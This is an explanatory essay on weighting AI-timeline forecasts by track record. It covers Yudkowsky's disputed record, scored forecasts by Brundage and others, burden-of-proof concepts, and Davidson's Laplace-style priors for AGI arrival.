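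Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought it was unfair to count the early examples. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also thought the old forecast was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

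Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. His misses from that period still count, but they would matter less to his next forecast if he had since changed how he forecasts. Garfinkel could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from them. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives a partial answer. In it, Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and he says that almost nobody at the time put probability distributions on such things. But he was still declining to publish probabilities for AGI dates when he wrote that essay in 2021, so his practice on this point had changed less than his opinions.

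### Originality and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky was one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that nobody could write a similar post about most other researchers because they had never made big claims, and that anyone breaking new ground would inevitably have a mixed track record.

Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question. He agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this did not mean people should give his probabilities unusual weight. By 2022, most people in the discussion already took AI risk seriously and wanted to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

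Garfinkel's follow-up gives reasons why the first person to champion an idea may judge it badly. For example, the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. People who accept an idea later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel cites Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk at first and later wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, all else being equal.

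Ngo also thought that the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky publishes nothing and a freak magnetic storm puts the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would be just as reliable. The shift is some evidence if people examined the arguments and found them convincing, but much weaker evidence if they were deferring, as Garfinkel suspected.

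The two men also disagreed about what deference is for. Ngo thought it mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities rarely change a decision. Another participant gave the counterexample of someone dividing money between reducing the risk from AI and preventing extinction from engineered diseases. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 50%, the work on diseases keeps half its value, but if the chance is 99.99%, that work can matter only in the remaining one case in 10,000.

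Ngo's answer was to correct a forecaster for overconfidence first and decide on a weight afterwards. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else thinks them 10% likely. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it about 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Without the correction, the same weight would give 34%. It makes sense to separate the two steps, because a person can have good ideas and still exaggerate them. But Ngo didn't base the halving or the 30% on a scored record, and Yudkowsky has published too few probabilities for anyone to do so.

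Ngo warns that people can seem reliable because they defer to others. Someone who reports the average opinion will make fewer embarrassing mistakes than someone who reports what their own reasoning suggests. If readers then trust the first person more, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers lose their influence on the average. A scorer can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for both the number their own analysis supports and the number they would bet on.

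### Who won the 2008 debate?

Yudkowsky has cited his debate with Hanson as evidence of his good judgement, saying that what happened was closer to his claims than to Hanson's. One of Garfinkel's critics went further and judged that Hanson had done much worse than Yudkowsky. Neither man gave scorable probabilities for most of his claims, so the evidence consists of later readers' opinions. Several of these readers split the debate into separate claims in comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post on the forum LessWrong (Jotto999, 2022).

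| Question in the debate | Who looks better so far | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI matter within decades, or take centuries? | Yudkowsky | Christiano, Kokotajlo |
| Will general methods beat knowledge entered by hand? | Yudkowsky | Christiano, Zack Davis |
| Do compute and data drive progress? | Hanson | Garfinkel |
| Can a very small team take over the world with AI? | Hanson | Christiano |
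| Will computer copies of human brains come before AI built from scratch? | Leaning to Yudkowsky | Christiano, Kokotajlo |

Hanson's worst prediction was that AI would be able to use CYC, a huge hand-typed database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have since learned from ordinary writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

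Christiano thought Hanson's timeline was especially weak. Hanson had asked researchers in several fields how far their field had come towards human level in the past 20 years, and from their answers he estimated a timeline of about 300 years. One of them, the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress on reasoning by analogy, which implies 400 years at a constant pace. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles like those Mitchell used in her research, and it solved nine.

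Yudkowsky did worse on how AI projects would be organised. Christiano pointed out that they had become billion-dollar projects in which scale and engineering mattered more than clever ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that ten good people could still stay close to the leaders. Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names in the credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become less confident in it, though he still expected small groups to be less than a year behind.

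The most dramatic claim, that an AI would improve itself abruptly, is still unresolved. When Hanson raised the idea of the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except for the last stage, after an AI had developed nanotechnology, and that he expected some years of build-up first. Garfinkel thought even this milder forecast was extreme and that Yudkowsky's reasons for it were far too weak.

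The table has no overall winner, because who did better depends on which questions matter for the next forecast. Yudkowsky's successes are relevant to whether general-purpose AI is possible within decades, but his mistake about small teams is relevant to how suddenly it will arrive and who will build it. The critic who would have taken more points off Hanson first wrote that Christiano agreed, then corrected this to say that Christiano thought Hanson had done better on whether progress would be sudden and concentrated in one place.

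### A record that nobody scored

Jotto999 thinks that such after-the-fact judgements do not amount to a forecasting record at all. He compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls. For Jotto999, a record earns a forecaster prestige only if it meets four conditions:

- The forecaster published the predictions before the outcomes were known.
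- The wording was clear enough for people to agree on whether each event had happened.
- Each prediction had a probability or another number.
- There were enough predictions to rule out a fluke or a flattering selection.

Yudkowsky's mockery of the forecasting site Metaculus provoked the post. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, one system that could play games and hold a conversation, and the Metaculus crowd moved its forecast date for a weak form of AGI much earlier. One forecaster described moving from 2034 to 2026. Yudkowsky called such shifts "excruciatingly predictable" and implied that he had made the same change years before. Kokotajlo agreed that the crowd should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined methods that researchers had already published. This may well be right, but anyone who can predict how the crowd will move can enter a forecast and earn points for it. Yudkowsky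 had not entered one, so he cannot be given the credit it would have earned him.

Kokotajlo also said Jotto999 had exaggerated, because none of the quotations showed Yudkowsky claiming a great forecasting record. Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo believes his AGI forecasts are better than the crowd's, but he accepts that he lacks the record to prove it and that outsiders can reasonably defer to Metaculus.

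Yudkowsky said he withheld dates because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and that AGI timelines harm people's mental health. The first fear is a reason to practice, as Jotto999 says, because forecasters get better at stating probabilities when they see their scores. The second is hard to accept from someone who had told the public that it was doomed. Jotto999 did praise Yudkowsky's bets with Caplan and Christiano, which can be scored.

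The four conditions must also apply to critics. Garfinkel's list fails at least two of them and, like Yudkowsky's claims about the 2008 debate, is weak evidence. A reader who rejects Yudkowsky's claims because they lack probabilities cannot treat Garfinkel's list as a scored record of failure.

### Records that ran early and late

Other forecasters have made dated statements that are easier to check, although the people doing the checking have not always been independent.

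| Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Too early about the profession | Nobody formally |
| Miles Brundage, 2017 | Eleven scorable forecasts about AI | Seven right | Brundage, with help from two specialists |
| Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause a very serious incident that year | Likely wrong | Jessica Taylor |
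| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI system will do more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year | Right | Taylor |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The pace of AI progress in 2025 | About 65% of the forecast pace, later revised to about 75% | Its authors |

Hinton is a good test of how far credit carries over to new forecasts, because few people have a better record on whether neural networks would work. He worked on them for decades while they were out of fashion and helped to create AlexNet. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals were still short of radiologists five years later, and continue to hire and train them. He has since said that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That may be so, but a medical student who took his advice would have given up a good career. He understood neural networks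 much better than radiology, which includes many tasks besides reading images.

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, left the most useful record of the five because he published a probability for each forecast. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, though the eleven probabilities and outcomes he lists give 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have given a worse score of 0.25. His average probability was 70% and he was right 64% of the time, so he was slightly overconfident, though eleven forecasts are too few to be sure.

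One of the eleven was what he called a "freebie", a 95% probability that human-level AI would not arrive in 2017. Leaving it out worsens his score from 0.21 to 0.23. The score depends much more on the grading of three forecasts about Atari video game scores, all of which he counted as successes. Two depended on a new system that used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the third on systems trained with somewhat more data than usual. Marc Bellemare, the specialist he consulted, said that none of the three would have come true if researchers had compared systems using equal computing power. Marking all three as wrong changes the score from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Brundage's original wording didn't mention computing power, so he was entitled to the points, but the three forecasts were closely related and amount to little more than one success.

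He also found that he did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a measured trend. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot", as when he gave a 60% chance to speech recognition being essentially solved. This pattern is a better guide to his next forecast than his average score, because a reader can check which kind of reasoning the forecast uses. His 2025 warning about dangerous capabilities, as Taylor quotes it, is not supported by a measured trend. It is also hard to grade, since AI could have been capable of causing such an incident without anyone using it that way.

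Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of deep learning, has been both right and wrong. In a 2022 essay he argued that deep learning was hitting a wall, and the next few years brought much more capable systems built with it. His 2025 forecast was more precise because it used a list of tasks, such as understanding a new novel, on which he and Brundage have a bet that runs until the end of 2027. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task but not any four of the tasks. A correct forecast about one year counts in Marcus's favour, but it does not make his earlier, vaguer claim correct.

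The scenario *AI 2027* was wrong about more than pace. It described a leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while its authors now put the actual lead at two months or less. They have published their grades for its predictions in a spreadsheet, so others can check them, and they lengthened their timelines during 2025. But they have no credit over a rival, in the sense used in earlier sections, because nobody published a competing scenario that forecast the same quantities.

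Taylor's grades come from *2025 in AI predictions*, the latest in a yearly series. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 that she graded, nine overestimated what AI would do and only one, her own, clearly underestimated it. The way she chose predictions may explain why her result differs from surveys about benchmark scores, which found underestimates. She collected statements that had caught her attention, and, as she says, people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. A survey also includes people who expect nothing remarkable.

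One of her entries shows that a forecast can miss and still compare well with others. The forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36. But if the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, he was less than a year early, while the median forecast among researchers surveyed in December 2024 was nearly three decades late.

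### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

All these records concern events a few years away at most. To use them to judge timeline forecasts, a reader has to assume that someone who forecasts next year's test scores well will also forecast the arrival of human-level AI well.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, then compared the groups' estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

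This result shows that a reader can't choose between high and low estimates for 2100 by asking which side has the better short-term score. It doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows yet which estimates are right. A score based on 38 questions also contains a good deal of luck, which could hide a weak connection. The institute will be able to test skill over a longer period when more questions resolve in 2030.

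The tournament also tried a substitute for accuracy that did not require waiting for outcomes. Participants predicted one another's forecasts, on the theory that this requires understanding the other side's position. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster research makes the world safer, reports that people who predicted others well expected much less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

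The author reads this as a sign that people who understand their opponents' arguments arrive at lower estimates. But the result may have a simpler explanation, since most people assume that others think roughly as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates would predict the others' answers better than those with high estimates, even without understanding their views. Someone with correct but unusual views would therefore fail this test.

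*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, points out that nobody can yet grade forecasters on predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived. The review adds that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI will pass 90% on a test by a given year, but badly calibrated on a vague question about human-level intelligence decades away. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

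Many people, including Yudkowsky in 2001, have been wrong by expecting AGI too soon, but nobody has yet been right about its date in a way that everyone accepts. Forecasters who expect it too late can't be proven wrong until it arrives. For now, any comparison of AGI forecasts will therefore tend to favour people with long timelines, and a fair scorer has to remember that their largest possible errors can't be counted yet.

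Expertise in AI is not a substitute for a forecasting record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) says that the AI researchers it surveyed are not known to have unusual forecasting skill. Their answers varied widely and depended on how the question was worded. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of low-probability events. The paper still says that researchers' answers can improve everyone's guesses if readers combine them with other evidence, such as hardware trends.

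Jotto999 makes the best argument for using short-term records anyway. If one group is well calibrated on three-year questions about AI and another isn't, both may still be useless on 30-year questions. But if either group is any good at those, it is more likely to be the first. This justifies giving the first group's long-term forecasts some extra weight, though it doesn't establish how much.

### Turning a record into a weight

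A rough calculation is possible if the reader makes one judgement explicit, which is how much of a forecaster's earlier credit applies to the new question:

relative weight = 2^(credit in bits × share that carries over)

The share is 1 if the new question is just like the old ones and 0 if the old ones are irrelevant. Suppose one forecaster is 1.5 bits ahead of another, about the lead that the experts had over the superforecasters on AI in 2022. The first now gives human-level AI a 40% chance by some date and the second gives it 10%. A reader who began by trusting them equally gets these results:

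| Share that carries over | Relative weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 to 1 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 29% |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 26% |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 25% |

It seems reasonable to carry over about half of a forecaster's past credit when they predict next year's scores on similar tests. For the date of human-level AI, 10% is a guess, because nobody has measured the true figure. At 10%, a forecaster would need ten bits of credit to double the weight given to their forecast. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits from the Olympiad bet, so he would need around 200 independent bets like it.

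The credit in the formula should come from the forecaster's full record, including failures. Readers should measure that record against a rival or a simple rule, and group related predictions. If there are no probabilities, or nobody to compare them with, the weight should stay close to its starting value. If the record shows consistent overconfidence, the reader should correct the new forecast for it before weighting it, as Ngo suggests.

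The most important reason to give a person's record more weight is that the new forecast uses the same kind of reasoning as the old successes. Brundage deserves more trust when he extends a measured trend than when he reports that a field is exciting, and Hinton deserves more trust on what networks can learn than on which professions will disappear. A record should also count for more if someone else wrote the questions and graded the answers, and if the forecaster has changed their methods after mistakes. Past forecasts should count for less if they were made long ago or were about another technology.

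For Yudkowsky, the calculation supports a moderate version of Garfinkel's conclusion. With a 10% share, the 2001 forecast lowers his weight by about a tenth if he meant a 70% interval and by about a fifth if he meant a 90% interval, compared with someone who had given a 10% chance to AI of that kind by 2020. His win over Christiano raises his weight relative to Christiano's by about 7%. These changes are too small to justify either treating his probabilities as special or ignoring them. A reader can still follow Ngo's advice and study Yudkowsky's arguments early without accepting his probabilities.

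## What burden of proof means and how starting probabilities set it

If a forecaster's record changes a reader's probabilities as little as the last calculation suggests, the reader's conclusion depends mostly on their starting probabilities. Many arguments about the burden of proof are really about those starting probabilities. But people also use "burden of proof" to mean a duty to argue or a standard of evidence before acting. Someone who has met one of these burdens may not have met the others.

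### A low prior, a duty to argue and a standard for acting

When some people say a claim carries the burden of proof, they mean that it has a low prior, so only strong evidence can make it likely. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry call this the evidential burden in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* (2013). Their example is the claim that alien spacecraft regularly visit the Earth. Given what scientists know about the distances between stars, such visits are extremely improbable, and a few blurry photographs are too weak as evidence to make them much more likely.

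Other people use "burden of proof" to mean a duty that arises in discussion, which Bodlović (2020) describes as an obligation to support a position once somebody challenges it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish this duty to provide evidence from the duty to possess it. A person who says that dinosaurs are extinct should have reasons for thinking so but normally needn't give them, whereas a person who denies it has to give an argument. The duty to provide evidence can pass back and forth as each side answers the other, but everyone who holds a belief always has a duty to possess evidence for it.

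People also use the phrase for the standard that evidence must meet before somebody acts. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a man who wants to clean the gutters and must decide whether a borrowed ladder is safe. Without good evidence that it's safe, he should stay on the ground even if he doesn't believe it's dangerous, because a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters. Pigliucci and Boudry call this a prudential burden. American criminal law imposes one because it treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one.

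The courtroom is an imperfect model for debates about AI. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, note that a court must reach a decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People in a discussion often just want to raise or lower each other's confidence. *Burdens Of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues for using part of the legal model outside the courts.

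Aijaz and colleagues also argue that when people want only the truth, both sides must meet the same standard of evidence. Claims that start with a low prior can still carry a heavier burden under a shared standard. Suppose a reader accepts a statement about AI only if she is at least 90% sure of it, and she gives human-level AI within five years a 1% chance. The claim that it will arrive by then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, or almost 10 bits, to reach her standard, while the claim that it won't needs no more evidence because she is already 99% sure of it.

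The dispute over *The basic argument for AI safety* mixed these meanings. The commenter who demanded extraordinary evidence combined a low prior with a duty to argue. That commenter could be right that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive within five years and still be wrong about whether to prepare for it, because the essay's 1% might justify doing some preparation.

How much evidence an action requires depends on its costs. A precaution is worth taking if:

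probability of the event × harm prevented > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived within ten years. It is worth taking if the probability of that arrival is above 2%. Now suppose a medical student is considering dropping out because AI may soon do a doctor's job. If leaving would harm her nine times as much if she is wrong as it would help her if she is right, she should leave only if she is more than 90% sure that AI will soon do the job. (These figures are invented.) A probability of 20% would therefore justify the precaution but not dropping out.

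Even when the stakes are high, people still need to estimate a probability. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that people who ignore prior probabilities can use the precautionary principle to paralyse public policy. They also discuss Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly doubting would be eternal. They ask why anyone should accept that God would punish doubters. Similarly, someone who argues from the stakes of AI has to defend both the size of the harm and its probability.

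### "It is far off" is also a forecast

Pigliucci and Boudry argue that background knowledge decides who carries the burden of proof. They reject the common assumption that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, in this case that human-level AI is coming, because anyone can reword a positive statement as a negative one. Their counterexample is the claim that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, which is positive but supported by such strong evidence that the burden now falls on anyone who denies it.

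They also repeat an analogy from Richard Whately, a 19th-century writer on rhetoric. A garrison may be safe inside its fort but lose if it marches out to fight in the open. A sceptic who says only that nobody has shown human-level AI to be near is staying in the fort. One who says it is at least fifty years away has marched out, because that claim about dates needs its own evidence. Any probability that a forecaster takes away from the next fifty years has to go to later years or to "never". Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 is 99% sure that it won't, and should expect to lose credit if it does.

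In 2022, Karnofsky emailed a sceptic, the economist Tyler Cowen, who published the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky wrote that he knew of hardly any specific arguments for a date after 2100. He didn't see how anyone could give transformative AI much less than a one-in-three chance this century, and he invited Cowen to say more if his own figure was far lower. The request was reasonable, but if the claim has a low enough prior, a sceptic can answer by defending that prior, without any argument about AI in particular.

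### Turning "too wild" into a number

In 2021, Karnofsky tried to turn four common reasons for doubting his own forecast for 2100 into such priors. He thought that people who find a claim too wild, such as that a start-up will be the next Google, usually have in mind a simple way of looking at things that makes it improbable.

One reason is that only one century can be the most important in history. Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance of being that one, because he thought transformative AI might end human control of the world and determine the future for billions of years. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million,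 and raising it to even 15% would take about 21 bits of evidence.

Karnofsky says this argument is close to what was once his own biggest doubt. He answers that our century is not a random one, because if people have billions of years ahead of them, we are living near the very beginning. Suppose people have a 10% chance of launching a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. Each of those centuries then has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being decisive, which leaves a burden of about 7.5 bits.

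Economic growth makes our time look even more unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and Karnofsky thinks it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Nobody knows whether the most important century has to fall within this period of fast growth, but if it did, the prior would be about 1 in 82 and the burden less than 4 bits.

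DeBoer's point that people are more likely to live in ordinary times is a prior of the same kind. It would be a good guide for someone who knew nothing about their own century, but we know a good deal about ours. It also concerns how important a period is, not whether AI arrives in it. Karnofsky thought transformative AI was much more likely to arrive this century than this century was to be the most important one.

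Another reason for doubt is that the economy rarely changes so fast. It has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, but AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If that were about to happen, growth should arguably be speeding up already. Karnofsky finds this reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which fits a model to that history and projects explosive growth (more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't treat this as a main forecast. The model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and researchers disagree about whether the data show steady acceleration or a series of separate eras. People have also had fewer children as they have become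 richer, which could hold growth back.

A reader who starts from economic growth over the last 200 years will therefore think explosive growth very unlikely, while one who starts from the last 10,000 may find it plausible. Neither can work out from this when AI will reach human level, because growth might not speed up until years afterwards, once employers have reorganised their work around it.

### The hype of 1956 to 1973

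People also say that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines for decades and have always been wrong, so today's forecasters probably are too. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) investigated this history for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing many published predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, where the field began, and 1973.

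Several leading figures of that period were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be working on the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

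Some of the most quoted predictions are less extreme in context, and others may be misattributed. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contained many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

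Researchers as a group were more cautious than these quotations suggest. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

No such computer existed fifty years later, so about six in ten respondents had been too optimistic. The other four in ten avoided that mistake, even though the survey took place near the peak of the hype.

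The record shows one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, followed by a long period after 1973 in which few experts said it might arrive within a few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems for narrow tasks. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and two of them were Moravec's.

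Past hype is a reason to discount enthusiastic forecasts, but it can't make human-level AI less likely than it would have been if nobody had forecast it. Suppose excited researchers would always say that it was twenty years away, whether or not it was. Their opinion would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a reader should keep the probability they already had. The failed forecasts are also partly the same evidence as the years without success, so a sceptic who counts both at full strength counts some of it twice.

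A sceptic with specific objections deserves more attention than one who complains about hype in general, because the general complaint applies equally to any method. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave reasons to doubt the particular methods AI researchers were then using. Muehlhauser considers these criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and guesses that he would have found them persuasive at the time.

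### What decades without success imply

The fourth reason for doubt is that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how much this should lower the probability. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only annual reports on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

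His starting point was a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, pretend to have already seen one success and *b* failures. The chance of success in the next trial is the share of successes among all the trials so far, real and imagined:

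chance in the first year = 1 ÷ (1 + b)

chance in the next year, after n failures = 1 ÷ (n + 1 + b)

The chance that the next year also fails is therefore (n + b) ÷ (n + b + 1). To find the chance that all of the next *m* years fail, multiply the chances for each year. Every denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves:

chance of m more failures = (n + b) ÷ (n + m + b)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

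chance of success within m years = m ÷ (n + m + b)

From 1956 to 2021 there were 65 years of failure, and 2036 was 15 years ahead. Laplace's own rule sets *b* at 1, while Davidson preferred 299:

b = 1: 15 ÷ (65 + 15 + 1) = 18.5%

b = 299: 15 ÷ (65 + 15 + 299) = 4.0%

Davidson counted 64 years without success and 16 years still to come, so his own figures are slightly higher, at 20% and 4.2%. He rejected Laplace's value because it implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Setting *b* at 299 gives the researchers a 1-in-300 chance in the first year and a 50% chance within 299 years.

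Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at several reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 on a conservative estimate, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 |
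| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class. The 11 examples he listed took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he tried to allow for that in the conservative estimate.

The formula with *b* at 299 gives about 4%, but Davidson's best guess for AGI by 2036 was 8%, because calendar years are a poor measure of effort. Many more people work on AI now than in the 1960s, and they use far more compute. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, his central estimate rises to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest AI systems, the estimate is 15%. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. He gave each way of counting a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI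 is impossible:

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%

His full calculation also reduces the weight on assumptions that made AGI likely before 2020. It gives a 15% weight to starting the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The result is 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%.

By the end of 2025, nobody had built AGI as Davidson defined it. He had calculated in advance that this would lower his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The lower estimate is now more relevant, unless he underestimated how much research and compute would grow. It still doesn't take into account anything AI systems have learned to do since 1956.

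The failures lower the probability surprisingly little. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, 65 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 365. For the formula to give a probability as low as 1% by 2036, *b* has to be 1,420. A sceptic who puts the probability at 1% must therefore assume that, when research began, it would take about 1,400 years to have an even chance of success. That assumption may be defensible, but it needs support other than the failures.

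A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to save themselves work since civilisation began. If every year counts equally, this lowers Davidson's estimate for 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern years, and his estimate was about 3%.

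### The burden in bits

A reader can now measure the burden on Karnofsky's forecasts, taking Davidson's best guesses from 2021 as the prior.

| Transformative AI by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | At least 10% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | Two thirds | 8 | 3 |

For 2100, the prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a probability of two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. The second is 8 times the first, which is three doublings, or 3 bits. The rows shouldn't be added together, because the same evidence can support all three forecasts.

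The comparison isn't exact, because the two men were forecasting different things. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco thought Karnofsky's forecasts reasonable overall but asked him to define transformative AI more clearly. AI that automates science might arrive before AI that can do virtually every mental task, so the prior for Karnofsky's event should probably be higher than 20% and his burden lower than 3 bits. He acknowledges the difference but doesn't say how large it is. Simon and Vasco also note that he never says how much weight he gives each source, which makes it hard to check where his 3 bits come from.

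Evidence about AI itself can help meet the burden of proof. The person in Davidson's thought experiment doesn't know whether computers can recognise a face or prove a theorem. Any result that is more probable if transformative AI is coming this century than if it isn't should raise that person's estimate, whether or not anyone predicted it. Christiano had thought that an Olympiad gold medal might be such a result, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for transformative AI by 2040. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for transformative AI this century, would meet the whole burden.

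Credit for past predictions is a much slower way to gather 3 bits of evidence, because so little of that credit may apply to the date of human-level AI. Direct evidence doesn't have this problem, though a reader still has to group related results. Such evidence can also lower the probability. In 2021, for example, Davidson thought his method gave too high a chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best AI systems were still so far from it.

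### Choosing the past cases

A common objection to all these priors is that the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Across Davidson's four classes, the chance of success in the first year ranges from 1 in 50 to a lower limit of 1 in 3,000. In his simplest model, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12% with the first figure and 0.5% with the second. He chose these classes because he could get usable numbers from them, and he describes the arguments from all of them as fairly weak.

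Other choices produce very different dates. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people interested in when AI will arrive, instead of counting years. If their number keeps doubling until AI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks the question will ask it during the last doubling. Anyone asking today should then expect AI to arrive soon. But people in 1970 could have reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning, and they would have been wrong.

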